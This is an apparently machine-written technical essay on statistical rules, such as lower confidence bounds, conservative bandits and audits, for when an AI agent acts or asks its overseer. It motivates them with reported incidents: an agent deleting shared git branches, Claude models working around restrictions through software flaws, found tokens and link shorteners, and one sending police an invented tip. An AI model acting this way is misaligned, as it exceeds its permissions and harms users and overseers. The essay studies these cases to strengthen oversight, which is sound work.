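# Lower confidence bounds on overseer approval as a rule for when AI agents should ask first

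## The choice between acting and asking

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as running commands, editing files, filling in forms and sending messages. Before each action, it can either go ahead or ask that person first. Asking every time saves the person little work, but an agent that never asks will eventually do something the person would have forbidden. One proposed rule relies on a pessimistic estimate of approval. The agent estimates how likely the person is to approve, subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in that estimate, and acts without asking only if the result, called a *lower confidence bound*, exceeds a threshold.

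*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal log of incidents. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches." In git, a version-control system, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the user's own machine, and others sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague and the deletion was irreversible. The user may have meant only the local branches, and the agent could have settled this with one short question.

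But questions take up the user's time. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, and users accept 93% of these prompts. People who click "approve" that often stop paying close attention to what they are approving, so each needless question also makes their next answer slightly less reliable.

The problem extends beyond code. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, sorts unintended actions by the company's Claude models into four categories. Claude had exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean-language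 digest of the report, explains that most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence: when Claude could not finish the task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, found an access token in the configuration file of a local government's map site and sent its requests directly to the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields blank.

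Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The cases also don't show how often Claude behaves this way, because the company searched its records for them and runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times. They do show that capable agents face a choice between acting and stopping during ordinary work, such as web searches and form-filling, and sometimes choose wrongly. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. As Park also notes, though, vague tasks come up every day in real use, so a rule for when to ask has to work on them too.

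### Terms

The *overseer* is the person or body whose approval the agent needs and whom it can ask. Approval is the overseer's verdict on one proposed action in its context, such as a particular deletion. An *approval model* predicts that verdict. It can be a table of past answers, the agent's own stated confidence, or a separate program like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model that stands in for the human approver. To *escalate*, or ask, is to stop and put the decision to the overseer. The *trigger* is the rule that turns a prediction into a decision to act or escalate. An *unapproved action* is one that the agent took without asking and that the overseer would have refused.

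*Coverage* is the share of decisions on which the agent acts without asking. *Selective risk* is the share of those actions that the overseer would have refused. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions and acts on 800 without asking, and the overseer would have refused 16 of the 800. Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. The two figures need to be read together, because an agent that always asks commits no unapproved actions but has a coverage of zero. An agent that never asked Claude Code's users for approval would have a coverage of 100% and, if that 93% acceptance rate reflected careful verdicts, a selective risk of 7%.

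The idea of steering an agent by predicted approval goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating rather than the one that best serves some goal. Christiano expected mistakes in this setup to do less harm than mistakes in a goal, because an agent with a slightly wrong picture of approval tends to be useless rather than hostile.

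Christiano also saw a problem with it. Suppose an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it gives a 1% chance of collapsing, while its overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the agent drives across, because crossing is very probably the best action and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

### What a question is worth

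Costs put that information back. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer would approve the action. Asking costs *c*, which covers the interruption, the delay and the wear on the overseer's attention. Acting costs nothing if the overseer would have approved, and *C* if not, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is no more expensive than asking when

(1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *c*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*C*.

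If an unapproved action is as bad as asking 20 questions, so that *C* = 20*c*, the agent should act only when the probability of approval is at least 0.95. The threshold drops to 0.75 at *C* = 4*c* and rises to 0.999 at *C* = 1,000*c*. A 99% chance that the bridge is safe justifies crossing without asking only if a collapse is no worse than asking a hundred questions, and a collapse is plainly worse than that.

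C. K. Chow worked out this reasoning for pattern recognition in a 1970 paper on what became known as the reject option. Under his rule, a machine declines to classify an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold that depends on the costs of errors and rejections. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) applied the rule to agents built on language models, which predict a person's yes-or-no preference. They proved that 1 − *c*/*C* is the only threshold that minimizes expected cost, provided the agent's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match frequencies, so that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 turn out right. They also observe that an agent implicitly decides whether to act or ask with every tool call and every committed change, even if no one designed a trigger for that decision.

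The threshold *C* should vary with the action. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier, because users can review those edits through version control, but deleting a colleague's branch calls for more caution. Setting the threshold for each action requires someone to estimate how bad each kind of error would be, which is harder than the algebra suggests.

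The formula also assumes that the overseer answers correctly. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) dropped that assumption for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one. If the answer is correct with probability *q*, the expected loss from asking is *c* + (1 − *q*)*C*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *c*/*C*. With *q* = 0.97 and *C* = 20*c*, it falls from 0.95 to 0.92. Shaikh also adds a term for the remaining work. When finishing the task alone would take substantial resources, this term favors handing over early, so the threshold starts higher and declines as the task proceeds.

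Sometimes the agent can also gather more evidence before deciding whether to act or ask. In Shaikh's model, more evidence does not raise the estimated probability on average, because the current estimate already equals the average of the possible later ones. But it can move the estimate well above or below the threshold, which is useful when gathering it takes little effort. The branch-deleting agent could have checked which branches the team had already merged, then asked about the rest, or perhaps about none.

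### Why an estimate is not enough

All of this treats *p* as known, but the agent only has an estimate of it, and an estimate of 0.95 can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the overseer approved 19 of 20 similar actions in one case and 19,000 of 20,000 in another, and let *C* = 10*c*, so that the threshold is 0.90. Both estimates clear the threshold, but an exact binomial calculation puts the 95% lower confidence bound at about 0.78 for the 20 actions and about 0.947 for the 20,000. The pessimistic rule therefore has the agent ask in the first case and act in the second. With one approval out of one, the estimate is 1.0 and the bound is 0.05. Anthropic makes the same point, that "one approval isn't a pattern," about its classifier, which sometimes took an earlier approval of a similar action as consent for a new one.

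In one formula, for an action *a* in a context *x*:

act if *p̂*(*x*, *a*) − *m*(*x*, *a*) ≥ 1 − *c*/*C*, and otherwise ask.

Here *p̂* is the estimated approval probability and *m* is the margin for uncertainty. The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound, a number computed from data so that the true approval probability lies above it with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The margin shrinks as relevant verdicts accumulate, so an agent that follows the rule asks often at first and less over time. The right-hand side depends only on costs.

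A decision theorist can object that the margin is a mistake. Expected loss is linear in *p*, so a single decision should depend only on the average of the agent's beliefs about *p*, not on their spread. With a uniform prior, which treats every approval rate as equally plausible, 19 approvals out of 20 give an average of 0.909. That is above the 0.90 threshold, so on this view the agent should act.

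This is correct for one isolated decision and a prior that deserves trust, but it is less reliable when the prior is a guess. An agent might handle 50 kinds of action, each with a true approval rate of 85%, and have seen 20 verdicts on each. By chance, about nine of the 50 will show 19 or 20 approvals, and the averaging agent will go ahead on all nine without asking, although they all belong below the threshold. Under the pessimistic rule it goes ahead on none, since even 20 approvals out of 20 raise the bound only to 0.86. Even with a good prior, there is a second reason to ask more often early on. A question produces a verdict that improves later decisions, while acting without asking often produces no feedback, so a question is worth more when the agent has seen few cases. The margin crudely accounts for that extra value. However, where the overseer would approve nearly everything, the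 early questions mostly waste the overseer's time.

### Where a trigger could come from, and how it fails

Four kinds of methods could determine when an agent asks. *Conservative bandits* are algorithms that learn by trial which option gives the most reward while keeping their running total close to what a safe fallback would have achieved, and asking the overseer can serve as that fallback. *Safe reinforcement learning with high-probability constraints* trains an agent over long sequences of actions and requires it to stay within a safety limit with a stated high probability. *Selective prediction* uses past cases with known verdicts to set a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate below a target on decisions the agent makes alone. *Conformal abstention* compares a new case's score with the scores of past cases. Its guarantee comes from the ranking and doesn't require the model that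 produces the scores to be accurate.

Each of these can go wrong when the confidence score is miscalibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost. For example, an agent that overestimates approval by 0.05 and applies a threshold of 0.95 acts whenever the true probability is at least 0.90. If *C* = 20*c*, acting at a true probability of 0.90 has an expected cost of 2*c*, twice the cost of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested eight language models and found that most overestimated their own accuracy. A margin for small samples does not correct this bias, because the margin shrinks as data accumulate while the bias stays the same. Shaikh likewise treats "confidently wrong" predictions as the most important failure, ahead of any flaw in the decision rule.

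Conditions can also change after someone has set the threshold. An agent may learn from a year of verdicts in a repository where one developer owned every branch, then move to one that 40 people share. The old verdicts and the bound computed from them were accurate, but they describe a different pool of cases.

The approval model may also be wrong about what the overseer has agreed to. Anthropic tried auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognized the danger, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether something the user had said authorized it. More data will not necessarily help. Suppose an approval model cannot represent the difference between local and remote branches, and nearly all the deletions in its records were local. After thousands of approvals, it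 will assign "delete old branches" a probability near 1 with almost no margin, and it will assign the same probability to the deletion on the shared server.

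## Computing a lower bound on approval

The simplest approval model is a tally. The agent sorts its actions into kinds, such as "delete a local branch," and records for each kind how many verdicts the overseer has given (*n*) and how many were approvals (*s*). The estimate *p̂* is *s*/*n*. The bound comes from working backwards to the approval rates that could plausibly have produced so good a record. If the overseer approved this kind of action half the time, 19 approvals out of 20 would be a freak result. At a rate of 0.9, a record at least that good turns up 39% of the time. Somewhere in between lies the rate at which its chance is exactly 5%, and that rate is the 95% lower bound. Statisticians call it the exact binomial or *Clopper–Pearson* bound. It is the value of *p* that solves

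Σᵢ₌ₛⁿ (*n* choose *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = *δ*,

where *δ* is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. A cruder bound follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963:

*p̂* − √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*).

Hoeffding's version also works for graded ratings between 0 and 1, but it doesn't account for how little verdicts vary when nearly all of them are approvals, which is when an agent needs precision.

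| Record | Estimate | Exact 95% bound | Hoeffding 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 59 of 59 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 299 of 299 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

For an unbroken run of *n* approvals, the exact bound is *δ* to the power 1/*n*. With *δ* = 0.05, the bound clears a threshold of 0.95 after 59 approvals, 0.99 after 299, and 0.999 after 2,995. Hoeffding's bound requires 600 approvals to clear 0.95 and 14,979 to clear 0.99. If there is a single refusal, the exact bound needs 93 verdicts instead of 59 to clear 0.95.

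The cost rule sets the threshold at 1 − *c*/*C*, and the required run of approvals is about 3 divided by the distance from the threshold to 1, or 3*C*/*c*. Each question costs *c*, so the whole run costs about 3*C*. Whatever the stakes, the agent can act on its own only after its questions have cost about as much as three unapproved actions. If an action comes up only twice a year, the agent will in practice never collect enough approvals to stop asking.

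The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many records, at most one in 20 of which would give a bound above the true approval rate. This error rate assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the overseer approved ten deletions with one click, those ten approvals carry about as much information as one.

### From a kind of action to a single case

A tally depends on how someone sorted the actions into kinds. Broad kinds mix local branches with shared ones, and narrow kinds collect too few verdicts to clear any threshold. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed kinds by computing a bound for each new case from the most similar past cases. In its setup, three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round the system either gives the current answer or continues,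 and if no round produces a high enough bound, it hands the question to a person. The bound is on the probability that an answer is correct, but the same method works for the probability that an overseer approves an action.

The system first reduces the debate to two numbers: the probability that the three models together give to the leading answer, and that answer's lead over the runner-up. It then finds the *k* past debates with the closest pair of numbers and computes the share of them in which the leading answer was right. That share can be too high for two reasons. The neighbors resemble the new case without being identical to it, and there are only *k* of them. The method subtracts a term for each:

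bound = share correct among the *k* neighbors − *b* − √(ln(12/*δ*) / 2*k*).

The bias term *b* is a limit on how much the true rate could differ between the new case and its neighbors. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the calibration set and fitted a smooth curve of correctness to it. They then took the largest difference between the curve's values at any two points no farther apart than the new case and its most distant neighbor. The last term is Hoeffding's margin. It includes a 12 because the system computes a bound after each of four rounds for three neighborhood sizes (128, 256 and 512) and keeps the highest for each round, so each of the 12 bounds gets a twelfth of the allowed error. With *δ* = 0.03, the margin is 0.153 for 128 neighbors and 0.077 for 512. But larger neighborhoods include more distant cases, which can increase the bias term. On one benchmark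 its median grew from 0.054 to 0.120 between those two sizes. If 507 of 512 neighbors were right and *b* were 0.01, the bound would be 0.990 − 0.010 − 0.077, or about 0.90.

The user declares a budget *β*, the highest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong, and the method divides it into three parts:

*β* = *δ* + *α* + *ε*.

The term *δ* covers the chance that the bound is too high, and *α* is the risk that remains when the bound is right, since the system acts once the bound reaches 1 − *α*. The term *ε* covers whatever the two numbers leave out of the full debate. Wang and colleagues fixed *δ* at 0.03 and *ε* at 0.02, so a budget of 0.15 leaves *α* = 0.10, which sets the threshold at 0.90. In the cost rule, *c*/*C* serves the same purpose as *α*.

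*β* limits wrong actions as a share of all cases. The corresponding limit on selective risk, *α* + *ε* + *δ*/coverage, is looser. At a budget of 0.15 and a coverage of 30%, this limit is 0.22.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions. The first two, which are routine, are that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable and that the two numbers are computed only from what the debate has produced so far. The third is that *b* is large enough. The fourth is that, wherever the system might act, the full transcript never justifies a confidence more than *ε* below the one based on the two numbers. Wang and colleagues tested the last two assumptions on held-out data, which can refute them but not establish them. In one test, a predictor with four features instead of two lowered the estimated correctness of an acted-on answer by as much as 0.021, just over the 0.02 set aside. If either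 of the last two assumptions fails with some probability, the limit on wrong actions rises by that probability.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. On four of them, it acted on 28% to 84% of the questions, got 89% to 97% of those right, and used 9–12% of its budget for wrong actions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from eight subjects, the budget was 0.38 and wrong actions came to 4.4% of all questions. About nine-tenths of the budget went unused partly because of how the experiment set the budgets, so the method's pessimism can't explain all of it. Each budget was a multiple of the task's error rate, and Wang and colleagues chose the multiple that let the method act on the most questions while using at most a tenth of the budget on training data. This procedure also gave the hardest tasks the loosest budgets, including 0.76 and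 0.77 on two of them, which Wang and colleagues call unfit for deployment.

The cost is easier to see when every task gets the same budget:

| Benchmark | Error rate after the last round | Coverage at *β* = 0.10 | at 0.15 | at 0.20 | at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 0% | 0% | 74% | 97% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 0% | 75% | 80% | 84% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 0% | 30% | 49% | 64% |
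| LogiQA | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| GPQA | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MuSR | 34% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On ARC-Challenge, the system answered nothing under the pessimistic rule, although answering everything would have produced an error rate of about 5%, well within the budget of 0.15. At a budget of 0.10, it could not have acted on any benchmark, because the threshold rises to 0.95 and even 512 correct neighbors out of 512, with no bias term, give a bound of only 0.92. Much of this caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, since the exact bound for 512 out of 512 at the same confidence level is 0.988. Wang and colleagues mention a tighter, variance-based inequality but kept Hoeffding's for simplicity because they expected only a modest gain from the tighter one. Whether an agent with a threshold of 0.95 or 0.99 ever acts can depend on which inequality is used.

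Local bounds also need a lot of data. When Wang and colleagues cut the MMLU-Pro database from 5,319 cases to 1,329, coverage at *β* = 0.15 fell from 27% to 0.1%. In theory, when two numbers describe each case, the gap between the bound and the true value shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, so halving it takes 16 times as many verdicts, compared with four times as many for a tally. Score thresholds tuned to the same coverage came within 1.6 percentage points of the bound's accuracy, so the bound did not find better cases to act on. However, the method derives a threshold from a stated budget before deployment, which matters when nobody can tune one by trial and error.

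### Margins from ensembles and posteriors

Two numbers describe a shell command in the middle of a long task poorly. A trained approval model can take in the whole context, but its score comes without a measure of uncertainty. The closest existing work concerns *reward models*, networks that developers train on human preferences to score a language model's responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several that produce an uncertainty *u* alongside each score *r* and use *r* − *wu* as the lower bound, with an adjustable multiplier *w*. Some are *ensembles*, in which several small networks on top of one language model score the same response, and *u* is the standard deviation of their scores. Others are Bayesian and start from a prior over the network's parameters. They approximate the distribution after training (the posterior) by a bell curve around the fitted values and derive *u* from its spread.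 *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: taking the average, and two pessimistic methods, taking the minimum or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

No theorem ties a given *w* to 95% confidence, so the confidence level of each of these bounds has to be measured against actual verdicts. RewardUQ groups lower bounds of similar size and measures how far they exceed the observed preference rate in each group. In its experiments, model size and the choice of starting weights had the largest effect on performance.

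A Bayesian bound depends on its prior too. For 19 approvals out of 20, a uniform prior gives 0.79, close to the exact 0.78. A prior equivalent to 100 earlier verdicts, 93 of them approvals, gives 0.89. This higher bound is sensible if the new kind of action resembles the old ones, but overconfident if it doesn't. For ensembles, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement among judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every member confuses local with shared branches, they will agree and the margin will be small.

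The margin should also cover only *epistemic* uncertainty, the kind that more verdicts can remove. Suppose two team leads take turns as overseer, and one approves force-pushes (which overwrite a project's shared history) while the other refuses them. After 500 approvals in 1,000 verdicts, *p̂* is 0.5, low enough that the agent should ask, and the lower bound is 0.47. Another 1,000 verdicts would barely change the bound. The leads' disagreement is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which *p̂* already reflects, so an approval model that also subtracts the predicted scatter of individual verdicts as a margin counts the disagreement twice. An agent with one approval out of two verdicts also has a *p̂* of 0.5, but its bound is 0.03, and further questions could reveal an approval rate of 0.99. Both agents should ask now, but only the second can expect the answers to let it stop asking later. The first would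 do better to record which lead is on duty, which would make much of the apparent randomness predictable.

### Choosing the best-looking action

A 95% lower bound holds for an action picked without regard to its score, but agents often draft many candidates, score them all and take the best. Suppose there are 100 candidates, each with a true approval probability of 0.6, and independent estimates that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.85. Subtracting 1.645 standard deviations gives a lower bound of about 0.69, which is above the true 0.6. Each bound has a 95% chance of lying below the true value, but the chance that all 100 do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and picking the highest estimate favors the ones that don't.

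Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that even when every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. With three equally good options, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation noise. With 30 options, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce the shortfall, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For options one standard deviation apart, their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

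Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate helps only when the margins differ. The rule will then pass over a candidate with a high score but little evidence behind it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes this rule and proves that its shortfall from the best candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. In the example, all 100 margins are equal, so the rule picks the action with the highest estimate, as before.

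The standard correction uses the *union bound*, which says that the chance of at least one of *N* bounds failing is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total at 5% for 100 candidates, each bound is allowed a 0.05/100, or 0.0005, chance of failing. The margin grows from 1.645 to 3.29 standard deviations, and the bound on the best-looking action drops from 0.69 to 0.52, which is below 0.6. The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates. To clear 0.95, a perfect record needs 149 approvals instead of 59 with 100 candidates, and 328 with a million. But *N* has to include every candidate the agent considered, including discarded drafts. Checking one growing record repeatedly is also a form of selection, because an agent that recomputes its bound after each verdict and acts the first time it clears the threshold has had many chances to clear it by luck. Wang and colleagues'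 factor of 12 covers their four looks per question. Sequential tests handle the related problem of choosing among many thresholds less conservatively.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which adjusts the estimates instead of widening the margins. The 100 estimates in the example scatter by 0.1, as much as noise alone would produce. Fitting a model of how much the candidates really differ would therefore give a difference close to zero and shrink every estimate to about 0.6. This method is less conservative than a union bound when the candidates are alike, but it needs a sound model of how they vary, whereas the union bound needs only valid individual bounds. The union bound is stricter than necessary when the errors in those bounds are correlated.

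### Verdicts the agent never sees

So far we have assumed that the overseer's verdicts are available. In practice the agent gets them mainly by asking, since the user may not notice a deleted branch for months, and silence doesn't count as a verdict. Learning theorists call this one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, after an inspector who must taste an apple to find out whether it is bad. When some rule available to the learner fits every case perfectly, a learner that sees all the answers makes either a bounded number of mistakes or a number proportional to the number of rounds *T*. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that one-sided feedback adds a third possibility, in which mistakes grow like √*T*.

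If a pessimistic agent's bound for some kind of action is too low, the agent asks, and the overseer's verdicts raise the bound. Asking therefore also serves as exploration, and the agent does most of it where it has the least data. If the bound is too high, the agent acts without asking and receives no verdicts that could correct the error. For example, a kind of action with a true approval rate of 0.94 has a 2.6% chance of starting with 59 approvals in a row, which would lift the bound above the agent's threshold of 0.95. The agent might then never ask about that kind again, even if the overseer's policy later changed. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) addresses the same problem in a learner that consults its expert when it predicts that the expert would disagree with a rule of thumb. The learner would never discover the disagreements it failed to predict, so it also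 consults the expert on a random sample of the cases where it expects agreement.

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) worked out how much random asking is enough. Their learner keeps a list of candidate rules and removes any that a verdict proves wrong. When the remaining rules agree, it follows them. When they disagree, it asks with probability *p* and otherwise follows one of the rules that favor acting. Over *T* decisions, a faulty rule survives for roughly 1/*p* mistakes, and the learner asks at most about *pT* extra questions. With *p* at 1% and 10,000 decisions, that is about 100 mistakes per faulty rule and at most about 100 extra questions. They also proved that no method can do fundamentally better, because any method that keeps mistakes well below √*T* must ask well over √*T* needless questions.

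*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to adjust the threshold for consulting an expert. The system always consults the expert when its confidence score is below the threshold, and consults with a small probability *γ* when the score is above it. Only errors that the expert catches move the threshold. Suppose that *γ* is 5%, that at most 10% of errors should escape review, and that the step size is 0.01. An error caught below the threshold lowers it by 0.001, since the system was already consulting the expert there. An error caught by a spot check raises it by 0.17, because for each error that a 5% check finds, about 19 others got through. The share of errors that escape then stays within 120/*E* of the 10% target, where *E* is the expected number of errors. This holds for any sequence of cases and any confidence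 score, however bad. But bringing the guarantee within one percentage point takes 12,000 expected errors, so it is of little use for an agent that rarely errs.

The overseer can also check a random sample of actions afterwards to measure selective risk. Suppose an agent has acted 10,000 times without asking, and the overseer reviews a random 2% of those actions and would have refused 3 of the 200. Each reviewed action represents 50, so the estimate is 150 unapproved actions, or 1.5%, and the exact 95% lower bound on the approval rate is 0.962. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a production system that triages content by quality, weights audited items in the same way because the system usually has labels for the items it escalated but not for those it passed automatically. A model that predicts approval can make the estimate more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends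 averaging the model's predictions over all actions and correcting the result by the errors found in the audited ones. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the evaluator controls which actions are audited.

The finite-sample guarantee in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) requires a constant audit probability, selection that is independent of the hidden errors, and a limit on how fast error rates drift. An audit of actions that an agent volunteers for review, or that a user complained about, meets neither of the first two conditions. A later review also comes too late to prevent a deletion on a shared server. For irreversible actions, the random audit therefore has to be a question the agent asks before acting, even when the bound is well above the threshold.

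## Conservative bandits: a running budget against a safe baseline

The simplest way to use a lower confidence bound is to compare each action's bound with a threshold. Conservative bandits instead use the bound to keep a running total of the learner's results. The learner may take a doubtful action if its total so far is high enough to offset a bad result.

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. Each option is called an *arm*, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits." In each round the learner picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Trying unfamiliar arms sacrifices reward now but may uncover a better one. The learner's *regret* is the gap between what it earned and what the best arm would have earned over the same rounds. A standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound," computes an optimistic estimate of every arm's payoff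 and plays the arm with the highest estimate. Little-known arms have wide margins of error and therefore high estimates, so UCB tries them early and can lose a lot at the start.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, looked for a way to limit those early losses. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. The current website is the baseline and earns *μ*₀ per round on average. After every round *t*, the learner must satisfy

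Σₛ₌₁ᵗ *μ*(*a*ₛ) ≥ (1 − *α*)*μ*₀*t*,

where *μ*(*a*ₛ) is the average reward of the arm it chose in round *s*, and *α* is the fraction it may give up, here 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the *budget*. It has to stay at or above zero throughout, so the learner can't run up a loss and promise to repay it later.

### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, goes through the same steps in each round:

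1. For each arm, take the average reward so far, then add and subtract a margin that shrinks as the arm is played more. This gives an upper and a lower bound, and the lower bound never goes below zero. For the baseline, both bounds equal *μ*₀.
2. Pick the arm with the highest upper bound, as UCB would.
3. Add up the lower bounds of all the arms played so far, plus the lower bound of the arm just picked, and subtract (1 − *α*)*μ*₀*t*. The result is a lower bound on the budget if the learner plays that arm.
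4. If the result is zero or more, play the arm. Otherwise, play the baseline.
5. Observe the reward and update the averages.

Each baseline round adds *αμ*₀ to the budget. Step 3 also applies the newest bounds to old rounds, so if an arm turns out to be good, the budget regains some of what was used on that arm while it was unknown.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the constraint holds in every round, and the regret after *n* rounds is at most of the order

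√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(*αμ*₀).

*K* is the number of arms besides the baseline, and *L* is a logarithmic factor that grows slowly with *n*, *K* and 1/*δ*. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB. The second is the extra regret from the constraint, and it doubles when *α* is halved. A cruder method plays only the baseline until it has enough credit to cover UCB's largest possible loss. This multiplies the main regret term by about 1/(*αμ*₀), or 12.5 when *α* = 0.1 and *μ*₀ = 0.8. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of order *K*/(*αμ*₀) in the worst case.

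The guarantee is weak over short runs. For 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and *δ* = 0.05, the paper's simplest choice of margin makes *L* about 66, so the second term of the bound is about 8,200 before constants. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over 10,000 rounds cannot exceed 10,000 anyway. The algorithm did much better in simulation, where its average regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

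### Asking as the baseline

When this is applied to escalation, each arm is a kind of action and the baseline is asking the overseer. If an approved action is worth 1 and an unapproved one 0, asking is worth 1 − *c*/*C*, because a question is *c*/*C* as bad as an unapproved action. So *μ*₀ equals the threshold in the cost rule. A baseline worth 0.8 means that an unapproved action is as bad as five questions.

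Suppose *μ*₀ = 0.8 and *α* = 0.1, and the agent asks about everything during a trial period. After 100 requests it has earned 80 and needed only 72, which leaves a credit of 8. An action with a lower bound of zero adds nothing to the guaranteed total but raises the required total by 0.72. The agent can therefore take 11 such actions in a row, using 7.92 of the credit, before it has to ask again. The constraint holds in every round even if the overseer would have refused all 11.

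These are also the actions that Conservative UCB tends to choose. An action it has never tried has a lower bound of zero and a very high upper bound, so step 2 picks it. Each such action requires (1 − *α*)/*α* requests, whatever the value of *μ*₀, because *μ*₀ cancels out. With *α* = 0.1 and no trial period, the algorithm would ask nine times and take an untried action on the tenth decision. Because the constraint protects only the total, the nine requests might all have concerned file edits, and the action they allow might be a deletion on a shared server.

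Choosing *α* is also harder than it looks. An agent that never asks satisfies the constraint as long as its average approval rate is at least (1 − *α*)*μ*₀:

| Cost of an unapproved action | Value of asking, *μ*₀ | Unapproved share at which acting and asking cost the same | Unapproved share allowed at *α* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5*c* | 0.80 | 20% | 28% |
| 20*c* | 0.95 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 1,000*c* | 0.999 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

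Giving up 10% of the baseline's reward is modest when the reward is revenue, which has a natural zero. Here zero is the reward for an unapproved action, so the worse that action is, the more 10% gives away. To keep the allowed share of unapproved actions near 5.5% when *C* = 20*c*, *α* has to be about 0.005, and one unknown action then uses up the budget from 189 requests.

Escalation also lets an agent learn without any allowance for risk, because the agent gets a verdict on the action it proposed. In the website problem, the company already knows what the baseline earns, so the learner gains no information by playing it and can only learn by taking risks. *α* therefore has to be positive, because with *α* = 0, baseline rounds would add no credit and the learner could never try anything unfamiliar.

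Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, built a similar feature into a bandit that learns from comparisons. In each round a person sees two options and says which is better. The constraint counts only the better of the two, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. When their algorithms fall back on the baseline, they show it next to a different option, and the linear version picks the one whose comparison would be most informative. Showing the baseline next to itself would also be safe, but the person's answer would be a coin flip, so the learner would stop learning when it was most uncertain. An agent could ask in the same way, by offering the overseer a safe plan (list the old branches) alongside one it is unsure about (delete the merged ones).

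### Contexts, unknown baselines and received rewards

In the basic problem, every arm is available in every round and has one fixed average reward. But an agent's options depend on its task, and approval depends on details such as who else uses a branch. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action in its context by *d* features and assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all actions, so a verdict on one deletion is also evidence about others. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, maintains a set of plausible weights and takes the optimistic action only if doing so would stay within budget under the worst weights in that set. The bound on the number of times it falls back on the baseline doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but it grows faster than *d*². This version is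 more realistic for escalation than the basic one if someone has chosen the right features.

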